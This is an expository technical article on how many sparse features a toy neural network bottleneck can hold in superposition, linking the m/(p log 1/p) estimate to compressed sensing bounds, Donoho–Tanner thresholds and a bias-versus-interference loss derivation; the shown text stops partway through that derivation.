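# How Many Sparse Features a Neural Network Bottleneck Can Hold

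## The bottleneck model and what counts as holding a feature

A neural network passes information from one layer to the next as a list of numbers. If a layer has m numbers (its width), every possible list is a point in a space of m dimensions. Researchers often find that properties of the input, which they call features, correspond to directions in this space. A feature might be that a text is in French or that a picture contains a curve. Only m directions can be at right angles to one another in m dimensions, but far more fit if they can overlap slightly. A network that stores more features than dimensions in this way holds them in superposition. Because the directions overlap, a reading of one feature also picks up a little of every other feature present in the same input. This unwanted signal, called interference, stays small only if most features are absent most of the time.

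The estimate at issue is that the bottleneck can hold on the order of m/(p log 1/p) features, where p is the probability that a given feature is active on a given input and log is the natural logarithm. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) took this form from the mathematics of compressed sensing. For m = 1,000 and p = 0.001, it gives about 145,000 features, up to a constant factor that the formula doesn't specify.

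### The model

The network behind the estimate is deliberately simple. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a value anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance, independently of the others. On average k = pn features are active at once. A matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n, compresses the input into a hidden vector h = Wx; this narrow layer is the bottleneck. Column i of the matrix, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i, because switching the feature on adds a multiple of wᵢ to h. The output comes from the same matrix transposed, a bias b with one entry per feature, and a cut-off:

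x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the mean squared error between x′ and x. Elhage and colleagues let this error weight some features more heavily than others. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) gives every feature the same importance, which makes counting features simpler.

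It helps to write out a single output, as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, do:

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. When feature i is inactive, negative interference does no harm because the cut-off sets the output to zero, which is correct. Positive interference causes errors, but a slightly negative bias pushes small amounts of it below zero too. That bias also lowers the output when the feature is active, which limits how negative it can usefully be. If a feature has no direction, a small positive bias makes the output equal to the feature's average, which is the best available guess.

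The interference is fully determined by x. But each output depends on only one weighted sum, so it cannot subtract the part that came from other features. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) conclude in *The Persian Rug* that interference therefore behaves as noise for this kind of readout. A decoder that considered all the features jointly could do better. Below, "ReLU readout" always refers to the restricted version, which means one linear map, a bias and a cut-off at zero, applied to each output separately.

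Without the cut-off, superposition does not improve this model's performance. The best purely linear network amounts to principal component analysis, the standard method of keeping the directions along which data vary most. When features are independent and equally important, each dimension reduces the error by the same amount, and Cowsik and colleagues note that the error therefore falls linearly as the width grows. Such a network does no better than one that keeps m features and discards the rest. The model needs both sparsity and the cut-off to hold more than m features.

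### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, n = 2 and m = 1. Let W = [1, −1]. The hidden layer is a single number, h = x₁ − x₂, and the two features point in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues call this an antipodal pair. With the bias at zero, the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), solves the case in which each feature is either on (1) or off (0). When only the first feature is on, h = 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0. When only the second is on, h = −1 and the outputs are 0 and 1. When neither is on, both outputs are 0. The outputs are correct in all three cases. When both features are on, they cancel, so h = 0 and both outputs are 0 when they should be 1.

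That failure has probability p², so the mean squared error on each feature is p². Whether this is small depends on what it competes with. A constant guess at the feature's average has an error equal to the variance, p(1 − p), and the usual score R² gives the share of that variance which a readout explains:

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

The score is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01, and it tends to 1 as p falls, so one dimension holds two features almost perfectly when they are rare.

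A linear readout of the same number h explains at most half the variance in the first feature. Its best estimate of that feature is p + h/2. Because x₁ and x₂ contribute equally to the variation in h, no linear function of h can vary with one but not the other. If only the second feature is on, the estimate for the first is p − ½, which is off by about half a unit. Making the features rarer does not help, because the mean squared error and the variance shrink in proportion. Shi and colleagues conclude that a poor score for a linear probe does not show that a feature is missing from a layer.

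If features are sparse enough, sharing the dimension gives a lower expected error than storing the first feature exactly and abandoning the second. When the output for the abandoned feature is always zero, the total error is p, against 2p² for the antipodal pair, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. A network with a bias can output the abandoned feature's average value instead, which lowers the error to p(1 − p) and the break-even point to 1/3. If active values range evenly from 0 to 1, as in the original model, a collision does less damage because the readout returns the difference between the two values, so 0.9 and 0.4 come out as 0.5 and 0. The pair's expected total error drops to p²/3, the error from abandoning the second feature becomes p/3 − p²/4, and the break-even point rises to 4/7.

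Guo and colleagues make the comparison for a wider network and general values. Adding one feature opposite an existing one has a benefit of order p and a penalty of order p², so when independent features are rare enough, holding exactly m of them without overlap is never the best arrangement. Opposite directions are not always best either. In a comment accompanying the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath solved the two-feature case with no bias exactly. He found that for frequent and important features the best weights can be nearly equal, both around 1/√2, which makes the two features nearly indistinguishable.

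### Three choices behind any count

Changing the distribution of feature values moved the break-even point for the same pair of directions from 1/3 to 4/7. The distribution matters even more in larger examples. Shi and colleagues attribute many apparent conflicts between published bounds to differences in the distribution of feature values, the class of decoder, and the permitted error.

If each feature is either on or off, and a single hidden dimension has the weights W = [1, 2, 4, 8, …], then the hidden value h is a whole number whose binary digits show which features are active, so h = 5 means the first and third are on. One dimension can then hold any number of features without error, at any p, provided the decoder can do arbitrary arithmetic on a number of unlimited precision. The scheme fails if feature values can vary, because h = 1 could mean the first feature at 1 or the second at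 0.5. It also fails for on/off features if the decoder must be a ReLU readout, because recovering the first feature requires telling odd values of h from even ones, which no single cut-off on h can do.

The model also assumes that the encoder is linear. In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues describe a nonlinear scheme that packs two continuous values into one by rounding the first and putting the second in the later digits. For example, to store 0.73 and 0.4 with a rounding step of a tenth, the encoder rounds 0.73 to 0.7 and puts the 4 in the next digit. The result is 0.74, from which a decoder can recover 0.7 and 0.4. They doubt that networks use such tricks widely.

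No decoder can distinguish two inputs that the bottleneck maps to the same point. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colour. Place red, green and blue at angles of 120 degrees in a plane and represent each colour as a weighted sum of the three directions. A dark red, with amounts (1/3, 0, 0), then lands on the same point as a salmon pink, with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3). The only remedy is to restrict the inputs. If at most two of the three may be present, every point in the plane has a unique reading, but this excludes salmon and white, which both need all three. Sparsity plays a similar role in the bottleneck model, except that it makes the ambiguous inputs rare instead of forbidding them.

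The number of features a dimension can hold depends on the permitted error, even with everything else fixed. Prieto and colleagues count a feature as recoverable if its R² is at least 1 − ε for a chosen tolerance ε. The antipodal pair with on/off features meets this standard when p is at most ε/(1 + ε). At p = 0.05 its R² is 0.947, which passes with a tolerance of 10 per cent but fails with one of 1 per cent. With the stricter tolerance it is better to store one feature exactly, so the dimension holds one feature instead of two.

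The feature capacity of a bottleneck is the largest number of features it can hold at a given m and p under a stated criterion of success. The term is ambiguous, since Shi and colleagues list seven different quantities that the literature discusses as capacity, some of which are not counts of features.

### Criteria of success

Low mean squared error is the criterion used in training. Because it is an average over inputs, it can be low even when the network fails completely on combinations of features that rarely occur. It also has to be compared with a baseline. If active features take values spread evenly over 0 to 1, a network that always outputs zero has an error of p/3 per feature. At p = 0.001 this is about 0.0003, which looks excellent even though the network has stored nothing. Dividing the error by the variance, as R² does, corrects for this.

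Support recovery requires the readout to give a positive output for exactly the features that are active in the input, which are called its support. The size of the output doesn't matter. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use this criterion for on/off features. The restriction is necessary because if active values could be arbitrarily close to zero, a faint feature would be impossible to tell from interference. They consider two versions of the criterion, one requiring recovery to succeed with high probability on random inputs and the other requiring it to succeed on every input with at most a given number of active features. The second is much harder to satisfy because it fails if even one combination of active features is not recovered.

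One of their examples shows that a readout can recover the correct support, meaning which features are on, and still get every value wrong. It has 50 features in 25 dimensions, arranged so that every pair of directions has an overlap of 1/7 or -1/7, and six features are on. A cut-off at 6/7 picks out the right six. What remains after subtracting 6/7 is too small, so they multiply it by 7/3. Each active output before the cut-off is 1 plus or minus some sevenths, so after the subtraction and scaling the only possible values are 2/3, 4/3 and 2. The true value is always 1, so each value is off by at least a third.

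Exact recovery of the values is the strictest requirement. It is also the usual one in compressed sensing, where decoders search for the sparsest input consistent with h instead of applying a formula once. A weaker requirement limits the largest error in any single feature. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also prove a guarantee of this kind, which allows fewer active features as the error limit gets smaller.

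### Counting features in trained weights

A trained network comes with no label saying which features it holds. The three common measures work from the matrix W alone.

The simplest is the squared norm of W, the sum of the squared lengths of all its columns:

‖W‖² = Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖²

In the toy model, a column has length near 1 if the feature has a direction and near 0 if it does not, so the sum of squared lengths, ‖W‖², is roughly the number of features held. Elhage and colleagues plot m/‖W‖², the number of dimensions per feature. However, columns can grow longer than 1 to compensate for a negative bias that shrinks the outputs. Cowsik and colleagues trained a network with 512 features, p = 0.045 and separate matrices for compressing and reading, in which the weight from each feature to its own output was about 1.29. If a single shared matrix produced the same weight, ‖W‖² would overstate the number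 of features by about 29 per cent.

Feature dimensionality measures the share of a dimension that one feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum in the denominator includes feature i. A feature at right angles to all others scores 1, and a member of an antipodal pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The scores can never add up to more than m, so their total does not give the number of features. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails form an antipodal pair along the remaining axis. The three features in the triangle score 2/3 each and the two in the pair score 1/2 each, for a total of 3. When directions are evenly spread and all features have the same score, the number of features is m divided by that score.

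Guo and colleagues prefer the participation ratio of the norms. With sᵢ for the length of wᵢ,

r = (Σᵢ sᵢ²)² / Σᵢ sᵢ⁴

If some columns share one length and the rest are zero, r is the number of nonzero columns. Three columns of length 1 and a fourth of length 0.1 give r = 3.02, so a very short column adds little to r. Unlike the squared norm, r does not change when all columns are scaled by the same factor. Guo and colleagues call the representation partial when r is below n and full when r reaches n.

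For evenly spaced directions of length 1, the squared norm and the participation ratio are equal. They differ in the last row of the table, where twelve short directions, each of squared length 1/6, form a circle in the plane.

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Squared norm of W | Dimensionality of each feature | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Triangle | 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 3 |
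| Pentagon | 2 | 5 | 2/5 | 5 |
| Twelve short directions | 2 | 2 | 1/6 | 12 |

The circle is the kind of solution that principal component analysis produces, and Prieto and colleagues show that its squared norm always equals m, however many features it includes. If the twelve features vary together so closely that two numbers describe them all, a linear readout recovers every one of them, and 12 is the right count. But with the same matrix, the readout explains only a sixth of each feature's variance if the features are independent, so a count of 12 would be badly wrong.

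All three measures share that weakness, because none of them includes p or the error. An untrained matrix with n random columns of length 1 has a squared norm of n and a participation ratio of n, whatever the data. The measures are informative about trained networks because training shortens the columns of features whose interference outweighs the benefit of representing them. Even then, interpreting the number requires knowing the loss.

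## An upper limit taken from compressed sensing

The measures above count the features that one trained network represents, not the most that any network of the same width could hold. Elhage and colleagues looked for such a limit in compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing a list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries, so m measurements of a list x with n entries form the vector h = Wx, as in the bottleneck. The theory assumes that x is k-sparse, so at most k of its entries are nonzero. A decoder in compressed sensing may run any algorithm on h, while the network has only a ReLU readout.

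### Recovering a sparse vector

A system with fewer equations than unknowns normally doesn't determine the unknowns, but it can if they are sparse enough. Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, note that 2k + 1 random measurements uniquely determine a k-sparse vector, however large n is, so 21 measurements are enough when k = 10. The obvious way to find the vector is to try every set of k columns of W, but this quickly becomes impractical, since 1,000 columns contain about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten.

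A much faster method is ℓ1 minimization. Among all the vectors consistent with h, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which standard optimization software can find. The three colour directions at 120 degrees show why this tends to pick sparse vectors, and when it fails. Those directions add up to zero, so adding the same number t to all three entries of x leaves h unchanged. If x is (1, 0, 0), the candidates are (1 + t, t, t). Their sum of absolute values is smallest at t = 0, so the method returns the right answer. If x is (1, 1, 0), the sum is 2 at t = 0, but t = −1 gives (0, 0, −1), whose sum is only 1, so the method returns the wrong vector. Allowing only nonnegative entries, as in the toy model, rules out t = −1, and the method then recovers (1, 1, 0). It still fails on (1, 1, 1), for which it returns (0, 0, 0), the same answer as for the empty input.

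Fast recovery requires more measurements. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) restates the classical theorem that some matrix with on the order of k log(n/k) rows allows ℓ1 minimization to recover every k-sparse vector exactly. Random matrices of that size work with high probability.

### Where the logarithm comes from

Part of the explanation is counting. A decoder that recovers x must at least identify which k of the n entries are nonzero, and there are at least (n/k)ᵏ possibilities. *Random Superposition*, an informal note by Edmonds (2024), uses this kind of count for on/off features stored in m bits. Since m bits have only 2ᵐ settings, m must be at least about k log₂(n/k). For example, 10 active features out of 10,000 need at least about 100 bits.

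A hidden vector holds real numbers, however, and one real number of unlimited precision can hold any number of bits, as the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 showed earlier. For the logarithm to restrict the number of dimensions, something has to limit how finely the decoder can tell nearby values of h apart. Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011), in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery*, impose such a limit by demanding stability. For every x, sparse or not, the decoder's answer x̂ must satisfy

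‖x − x̂‖₁ ≤ C × (the smallest ‖x − x′‖₁ over all k-sparse x′)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and C is a constant. If x is k-sparse, the right-hand side is zero and recovery has to be exact. If x also has a tail of small extra entries, the error may be at most C times the size of the tail.

The proof is a packing argument. It starts with a large collection of on/off vectors, each with k ones, such that any two differ in at least k places. The logarithm of the collection's size can be of order k log(n/k). Each vector is the centre of a ball containing everything within distance γk, where γ = 1/(3 + 2C). W can't map points in two different balls to the same h. If it did, the decoder would return a single answer for both points, and by the stability requirement that answer would lie within (1 + C)γk of both centres. The centres would then be less than k apart, which contradicts the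 choice of the collection.

So the images of the balls cannot overlap. They all fit inside the image of one larger ball of radius (1 + γ)k, which in m dimensions has (1 + 1/γ)ᵐ times the volume of each small ball's image. The collection therefore has at most (4 + 2C)ᵐ members. Each dimension adds at most log(4 + 2C), or about 1.8 when C = 1, to the logarithm of the collection's size, so m must be at least of order k log(n/k).

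The encoder's linearity matters here because, as Do Ba and colleagues point out, a nonlinear encoder could store the k largest values and their positions in about 2k numbers, with no logarithmic factor.

### The argument of Elhage and colleagues

A ReLU readout is one decoder among many, and a weak one. If no decoder can recover k-sparse vectors from fewer than about k log(n/k) measurements, a ReLU readout can't either. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) stress that the bound of Do Ba and colleagues covers decoders with unlimited computing power. A minimum width for a given number of features is also a maximum number of features for a given width. In the toy model the number active is about k = pn, so n/k = 1/p. Writing c for the unknown constant,

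m ≥ c k log(n/k) = c p n log(1/p), and therefore n ≤ m/(c p log(1/p)).

Elhage and colleagues also interpret the formula in terms of information. In this reading, log(1/p) is the surprisal of an active feature, a measure of how unexpected it is, and pn is the expected number of active features in one input. They regard a limit linear in m as good news for anyone hoping to eliminate superposition. But the limit rises steeply as features get rarer, and is 6.7 times as high at p = 0.001 as at p = 0.01.

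An appendix to their paper turns this into a theorem, in which the matrix W₁ that compresses and the matrix W₂ that reads can be different. The theorem assumes that the network's output is within a small distance ε of x for all x, and that W₁ has the restricted isometry property, which means that it nearly preserves the length of every k-sparse vector. Under these assumptions, m is at least of order k log(n/k).

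The proof builds a compressed-sensing decoder around the network. Given h, the decoder computes the network's output and keeps the k largest entries, whose positions should identify the active features. It then solves W₁x′ = h for a vector x′ with nonzero entries only in those positions, which replaces the approximate values with exact ones. The result would be a sparse recovery algorithm with C = 1, to which the lower bound of Do Ba and colleagues applies.

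Elhage and colleagues concede that the connection is not entirely straightforward, and it has several gaps. No network can satisfy the accuracy assumption for all x, since some very different inputs share the same h, as the colours did. The assumption makes sense only for sparse inputs, but the proof by Do Ba and colleagues relies on inputs with tails. The last step of the construction also fails for these inputs, since there may be no k-sparse vector that reproduces h.

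Picking out the k largest entries also requires every active value to be large enough to distinguish from the error. In the toy model, active values can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no fixed ε is small enough for every input.

The restricted isometry property is a bigger problem. If a matrix has it in a strong enough form, ℓ1 minimization recovers x stably from h. By the theorem of Do Ba and colleagues, the matrix must then have at least order k log(n/k) rows, whatever readout follows and however accurate the network is. Trained toy models also often violate the property. Turning on both members of an antipodal pair gives an input of length √2 and a hidden vector of length zero, so a single such pair violates it for any k of 2 or more. The appendix therefore doesn't prove an upper limit for the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained.

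The theorem of Do Ba and colleagues is a statement about growth and gives poor numerical limits even where it applies. With C = 1 and p = 0.01, its explicit constant gives m ≥ 0.9k, which allows about 111,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. The elementary requirement that m be at least k gives a tighter limit of 100,000. The logarithm makes the theorem's limit tighter than the elementary one only when p is below about 0.007.

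### Exponentially many or linearly many

Descriptions of superposition often mention exponentially many features, partly because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in m dimensions can grow exponentially with m. Elhage and colleagues cite this fact as motivation. Edmonds gives a version with constants, in which e^(δ²m/4) random directions are likely to have no pairwise overlap greater than δ. In 1,000 dimensions, that is about 22,000 directions for δ = 0.2 and about 6 billion for δ = 0.3.

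But Shi and colleagues caution that even if every pair of directions is well separated, a decoder may not be able to recover the active features from the sum of their directions. If five active features each overlap a sixth by 0.2, they can produce a reading of 1 on the sixth even though it is off.

Compressed sensing does deal with sums, and it too seems to permit exponential growth. Solving m = c k log(n/k) for n gives

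n = k exp(m/(ck)),

which is exponential in m if k stays constant. Garg and colleagues reach an exponential count of the same type for a single linear readout, although the width they need grows roughly as k² in place of k. If p stays constant instead, k grows in proportion to n, and the same equation gives n = m/(c p log(1/p)), which is linear in m.

The difference is easy to see with numbers. The table uses c = 2 as an illustration, so that m = 2k log(n/k).

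| Held constant | Features at m = 500 | Features at m = 1,000 | Features at m = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 7 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10²² | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| p = 0.01 | 5,400 | 10,900 | 21,700 |
| p = 0.001 | 36,200 | 72,400 | 144,800 |

The rows don't contradict one another, because they assume different activation probabilities. With 5 × 10²² features and ten active at a time, each feature has an activation probability of about 2 × 10⁻²². At that probability, the linear formula also gives 5 × 10²² features, but most of them would be too rare to appear in any training set.

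Which quantity stays constant depends on what the features represent. If each feature stands for one possible current word, exactly one is active however large the vocabulary is, and adding words makes the existing ones rarer on average. If each feature is a separate property with its own frequency, adding features increases the number active at once. The toy model is the second kind because its p is fixed, so linear growth in m applies to it.

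### The Donoho–Tanner thresholds

The constant 2 in the table is close to a proven one. Donoho and Tanner used geometry to find the exact point at which ℓ1 minimization stops working for random Gaussian matrices. The vectors whose entries have absolute values that add up to at most 1 form a solid with flat faces, which in three dimensions is an octahedron. Sparse vectors lie on its corners, edges and other low-dimensional faces. The matrix W projects this solid into m dimensions, and ℓ1 minimization recovers a vector if the face it lies on is still on the outside of the projected solid.

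With the three colour directions, the shadow of the octahedron is a hexagon. All six corners of the octahedron remain corners of the hexagon, so the method recovers every input with one active feature. Only six of the octahedron's twelve edges remain edges of the hexagon, including the one that contains (1, −1, 0), up to scale. The edge for (1, 1, 0) falls inside the hexagon, which is why the method got that input wrong.

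Counting faces in high dimensions gives two thresholds. When n is much larger than m and both are large, ℓ1 minimization recovers the typical k-sparse vector if

m > 2k log(n/m)

and fails to do so reliably below that. It recovers every k-sparse vector, including the most awkward, if

m > 2e k log(n/(m√π)),

where e is about 2.72. Guaranteeing success on all sparse vectors therefore costs nearly three times as many dimensions as success on almost all of them. The leading constants stay the same for vectors with no negative entries, such as the toy model's inputs.

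At moderate sparsity, the signs of the entries do matter. When n = 2m, the method recovers typical vectors with up to 0.38m nonzero entries of either sign, or 0.56m if none are negative. These limits drop to 0.09m and 0.13m if the method must work for all vectors.

The formulas also hold when n grows faster than any multiple of m, as long as log n stays small compared with m. This excludes the case where n grows exponentially in m while k stays constant.

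*Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009) states the threshold for typical vectors in terms of random inputs whose entries are independent and mostly zero, which is how the toy model generates its data. Substituting k = pn gives

2p(n/m) log(n/m) = 1.

At p = 0.001 the solution is n/m ≈ 107, or about 107,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. The table lists 72,400 for the same case because it uses log(n/k) in place of log(n/m). The relative difference between the two figures shrinks slowly as p falls, and is still almost 30 per cent at p = 10⁻⁶.

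*Optimally Tuned Iterative Reconstruction Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009) reports that the observed share of successful recoveries falls from one to zero in a narrow zone around the predicted threshold. It also notes that guarantees based on the restricted isometry property cover a much smaller region than the one in which the method succeeds, which is another reason not to treat the property as a condition for superposition.

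Elhage and colleagues saw a resemblance between this transition and the sudden changes in their own models as sparsity varies. They added that the link isn't obvious, because the compressed-sensing result is about recovering the whole vector, while theirs is about single features.

These thresholds describe one decoder applied to random directions. A better decoder could exceed them, so they are not upper limits on every network. They are useful here as a benchmark because their constant is known, while the theorem of Do Ba and colleagues doesn't give a useful one.

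### Does the limit apply to average error?

The results so far concern exact or stable recovery, whereas training minimizes average error, which can be low even if the network fails completely on rare inputs. This easier criterion can raise the feature capacity but not lower it, so an upper limit that holds for stable recovery might be too low for a trained network.

This objection is serious for the theorem of Do Ba and colleagues. Their proof depends on tails arranged to cause as much confusion as possible, and inputs to the toy model have no tails. Do Ba and colleagues also show that if the tail is random instead, order k measurements are enough to identify the sparse part with high probability, and the logarithm disappears. A random tail spreads thinly over all n entries, so it moves h very little.

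They also prove a version in which W is random and the decoder may fail a quarter of the time on any given x. The logarithm reappears, but again because of unusual inputs, unlike any in the toy model's data. Each input is a sum of about log n different sparse vectors at widely separated scales, so a decoder that can recover the largest could subtract it and go on to the next.

The ℓ1 threshold, by contrast, stays the same when the criterion changes from exact recovery to average error. Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2010), in *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing*, add random noise to the measurements and divide the mean squared error of an ℓ1 decoder by the noise variance. This ratio stays bounded up to a certain boundary and is unbounded beyond it. The boundary is identical to the one for exact recovery without noise.

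A network could still hold more features than this threshold allows if a modest error is acceptable, such as leaving 10 per cent of the variance unexplained. Without noise, crossing the threshold makes the error of ℓ1 minimization positive, but not necessarily large.

If a ReLU readout must recover sparse inputs with the stability that Do Ba and colleagues require, no arrangement of directions can hold more than on the order of m/(p log(1/p)) features. The limit's linear growth in m has broader support, because it assumes only that each active feature takes up at least some fixed fraction of a dimension. Under that assumption, pn cannot exceed a fixed multiple of m, whatever the criterion of success.

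The factor log(1/p) is less certain. It appears in these proofs because they require stability or use ℓ1 minimization, and exact recovery with unlimited precision is possible without it. If the factor also applies to networks trained on average error, the reason must be how a ReLU readout handles interference.

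## Deriving the formula from interference and the bias

The factor log(1/p) does appear when the criterion is average error, but it comes from the negative bias, not from stability. The bias suppresses inactive outputs and also weakens active ones. As features get rarer, there are more inactive outputs for each active one, so the best bias grows relative to the interference. Cowsik and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both derive a formula for the loss from this trade-off.

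Guo and colleagues split the n features into two groups: r features that have directions of equal length and share a single bias, and n − r features that have no direction. They treat the interference on each feature in the first group as random noise, calculate the loss for every possible r, and choose the r that minimizes it. They call this the partial random projection approximation because the first group's directions interfere with one another about as much as random directions would.

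Let v be the value of a feature when it is active, with mean v̄, variance Var(v) and mean square E[v²]. Guo and colleagues use values spread evenly from 0 to 2, which have mean 1, variance 1/3 and mean square 4/3. Stretching the range from 0–1 to 0–2 doubles the best bias and quadruples every error, so it doesn't change which features are worth holding. The running example uses these values with m = 100 and p = 0.01.

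### The strength of the interference

Before the cut-off, the output for a held feature i is

g(xᵢ + ηᵢ) + b, where ηᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ cᵢⱼ xⱼ.

Here g is the squared length of the directions, which acts as a gain on the signal, b is the bias, and cᵢⱼ is the overlap between directions i and j after scaling both to length 1. The sum runs over the other held features. The bias can cancel the sum's average but not its variance. If features are independent, the variances of the terms add, and each term contributes about cᵢⱼ² p E[v²].

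The directions can't all have small overlaps, because they share m dimensions. To see the limit, put all the overlaps in a square table with r rows and r columns. The diagonal entries are 1, so the eigenvalues of the table add up to r, and at most m of them can be nonzero. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when m eigenvalues equal r/m each. That minimum is r²/m. Subtracting the r ones on the diagonal and dividing by the r(r − 1) other entries gives the Welch bound:

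mean squared overlap ≥ (r − m)/(m(r − 1)), or about 1/m when r is much larger than m.

Cowsik and colleagues prove the same floor for networks with separate matrices for compressing and reading. When the number of features is a power of two, they also construct directions that reach it exactly. They start from a square table of 1s and −1s, with one row and one column per feature, whose rows are all at right angles to one another. They then keep any m of the rows and divide the entries by √m. Each feature's direction is its column in the resulting table, which has length 1.

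Very little depends on such careful construction. Random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, which is 0.01 in 100 dimensions, and the floor for 2,000 features is 0.0095. The variance of the interference is therefore about

σ² = p r E[v²]/m

for either choice. With 2,000 features held, about 20 are active at once, σ² is 0.27 and σ is 0.52. A typical amount of interference is thus about half the average value of an active feature.

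Both analyses also assume that the interference has a Gaussian distribution, as a sum of many small independent terms usually does. Cowsik and colleagues checked that no handful of overlaps dominates the sum in large trained networks. The approximation also requires many features to be active at once, so pr must be well above 1, however large n is. If only one other feature were active at a time, the interference would equal a single overlap times a single value, and its distribution would not look Gaussian.

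### How negative the bias must be

When a held feature is inactive, its error is the square of the interference that gets past the cut-off. If the gain is close to 1 and the bias is b = −βσ, where σ is the noise width, the share of the noise variance that gets through is 50 per cent at β = 0, 7.5 per cent at β = 1, 0.6 per cent at β = 2 and 0.02 per cent at β = 3. For large β it falls roughly as e^(−β²/2).

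The leak from one inactive output is small, but there are about 1/p inactive outputs for each active one. To make their combined error comparable with the error on the active feature, the bias has to cut the leak to a fraction of order p. Setting e^(−β²/2) = p gives

β = √(2 log(1/p)).

Measured in noise widths, the bias is 2.1 at p = 0.1, 3.0 at p = 0.01 and 3.7 at p = 0.001, so dividing p by ten changes it only modestly. Cowsik and colleagues use this argument to find how the bias scales, and Guo and colleagues obtain the factor of 2 by minimizing the loss.

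Statisticians already knew the rule from the problem of estimating a long list of numbers, most of them zero, when each is observed with its own Gaussian noise. Donoho and colleagues review this problem. The standard method, soft thresholding, moves every observation towards zero by a fixed amount and outputs zero for any that would cross zero. For positive signals, a ReLU with a negative bias does the same thing. As p gets small, the best threshold against the least favourable signal approaches σ√(2 log(1/p)), and the mean squared error per entry approaches 2σ²p log(1/p).

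The same calculation gives the threshold for ℓ1 minimization. Donoho and colleagues place the boundary where the error of soft thresholding, for noise of variance 1, equals m/n. Using the approximate error gives m = 2k log(n/k), the leading behaviour of the Donoho–Tanner threshold. The logarithms in compressed sensing and in the bias therefore both come from the tail of the Gaussian distribution.

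### What rescaling can repair

A gain g larger than 1 only partly offsets the bias for an active feature, because multiplication can't undo a subtraction at every value.

Write B for the size of the bias, so b = −B. Ignoring noise and the cut-off, the error on an active feature is

(g − 1)v − B.

The mean square of this error is smallest when g = 1 + B v̄/E[v²], where it equals B² Var(v)/E[v²]. Without rescaling it would be B², so rescaling removes a fraction v̄²/E[v²] of the mean square. That fraction is three quarters when v is uniformly distributed between zero and any maximum.

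With B = 0.3 and values between 0 and 2, the best gain is 1.225. A value of 4/3 then comes out exactly, 0.5 comes out as 0.31, and 2 comes out as 2.15, so the readout increases the contrast between weak and strong activations. If every active feature had the same value, one gain would correct all of them, which is why the on/off features that Ivanitskiy and colleagues study behave differently.

The formula fits the network that Cowsik and colleagues trained, which had a gain of about 1.29 and biases around −0.18. For values between 0 and 1, the formula gives a gain of 1 + 0.18 × 1.5 = 1.27.

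### The loss for each held feature

These steps combine into a single expression. A feature is active with probability p, and its mean squared error when active is about B² Var(v)/E[v²]. Substituting B² = 2σ² log(1/p) and σ² = p r E[v²]/m gives

loss per held feature ≈ 2 Var(v) p² r log(1/p)/m.

One factor of p appears because this error occurs only when the feature itself is active, and the other because the interference depends on how many other features are active. E[v²] cancels because a larger mean square strengthens the interference but also increases the share of the error that rescaling corrects.

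When all n features are held, this agrees with the scaling derived by Cowsik and colleagues, who find that the loss per feature is at most of order (p²n/m) log(1/p) when m is much larger than pn. They leave the gain at 1, which affects only the constant. They also account for active features whose values are so small that the bias pushes their outputs to zero. A fraction of order B of active values is this small, and each contributes a squared error of at most order B², so their total contribution is of order B³ and becomes negligible as B shrinks.

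Most of the loss in this formula comes from the bias. Interference on active features directly adds only about pσ², with no logarithmic factor. Cowsik and colleagues show that no function applied separately to each output can reduce the loss below that order.

The formula keeps only the largest term, but the others are not negligible at realistic sparsity. Guo and colleagues give a fuller expression that includes the leak from inactive outputs and the direct effect of interference. At p = 0.01, this expression is smallest at β = 2.16, well below the 3.03 from the simple rule. The resulting losses are closer, at 0.025σ² for the fuller expression and 0.023σ² for the simple one, because the simple rule's overly large bias largely offsets its omission of the other errors.

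### Holding a feature or dropping it

If a feature has no direction, outputting zero for it gives an expected squared error of p E[v²]. In the example, outputting the feature's average instead lowers this only from 0.01333 to 0.01323. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) calculates the error the same way for features with different frequencies, and the total error from the dropped features is 4/3 times the sum of their activation probabilities.

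The cost of dropping a feature doesn't depend on the width or on what else the network holds. The cost of holding one rises in proportion to r. The two are equal when

r = m E[v²]/(2 Var(v) p log(1/p)).

In the example this is about 4,340 features. It would be a mistake to take that as the best number to hold, because every additional feature also interferes with those already held. The quantity to minimize is the total error:

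r × 2 Var(v) p² r log(1/p)/m + (n − r) p E[v²].

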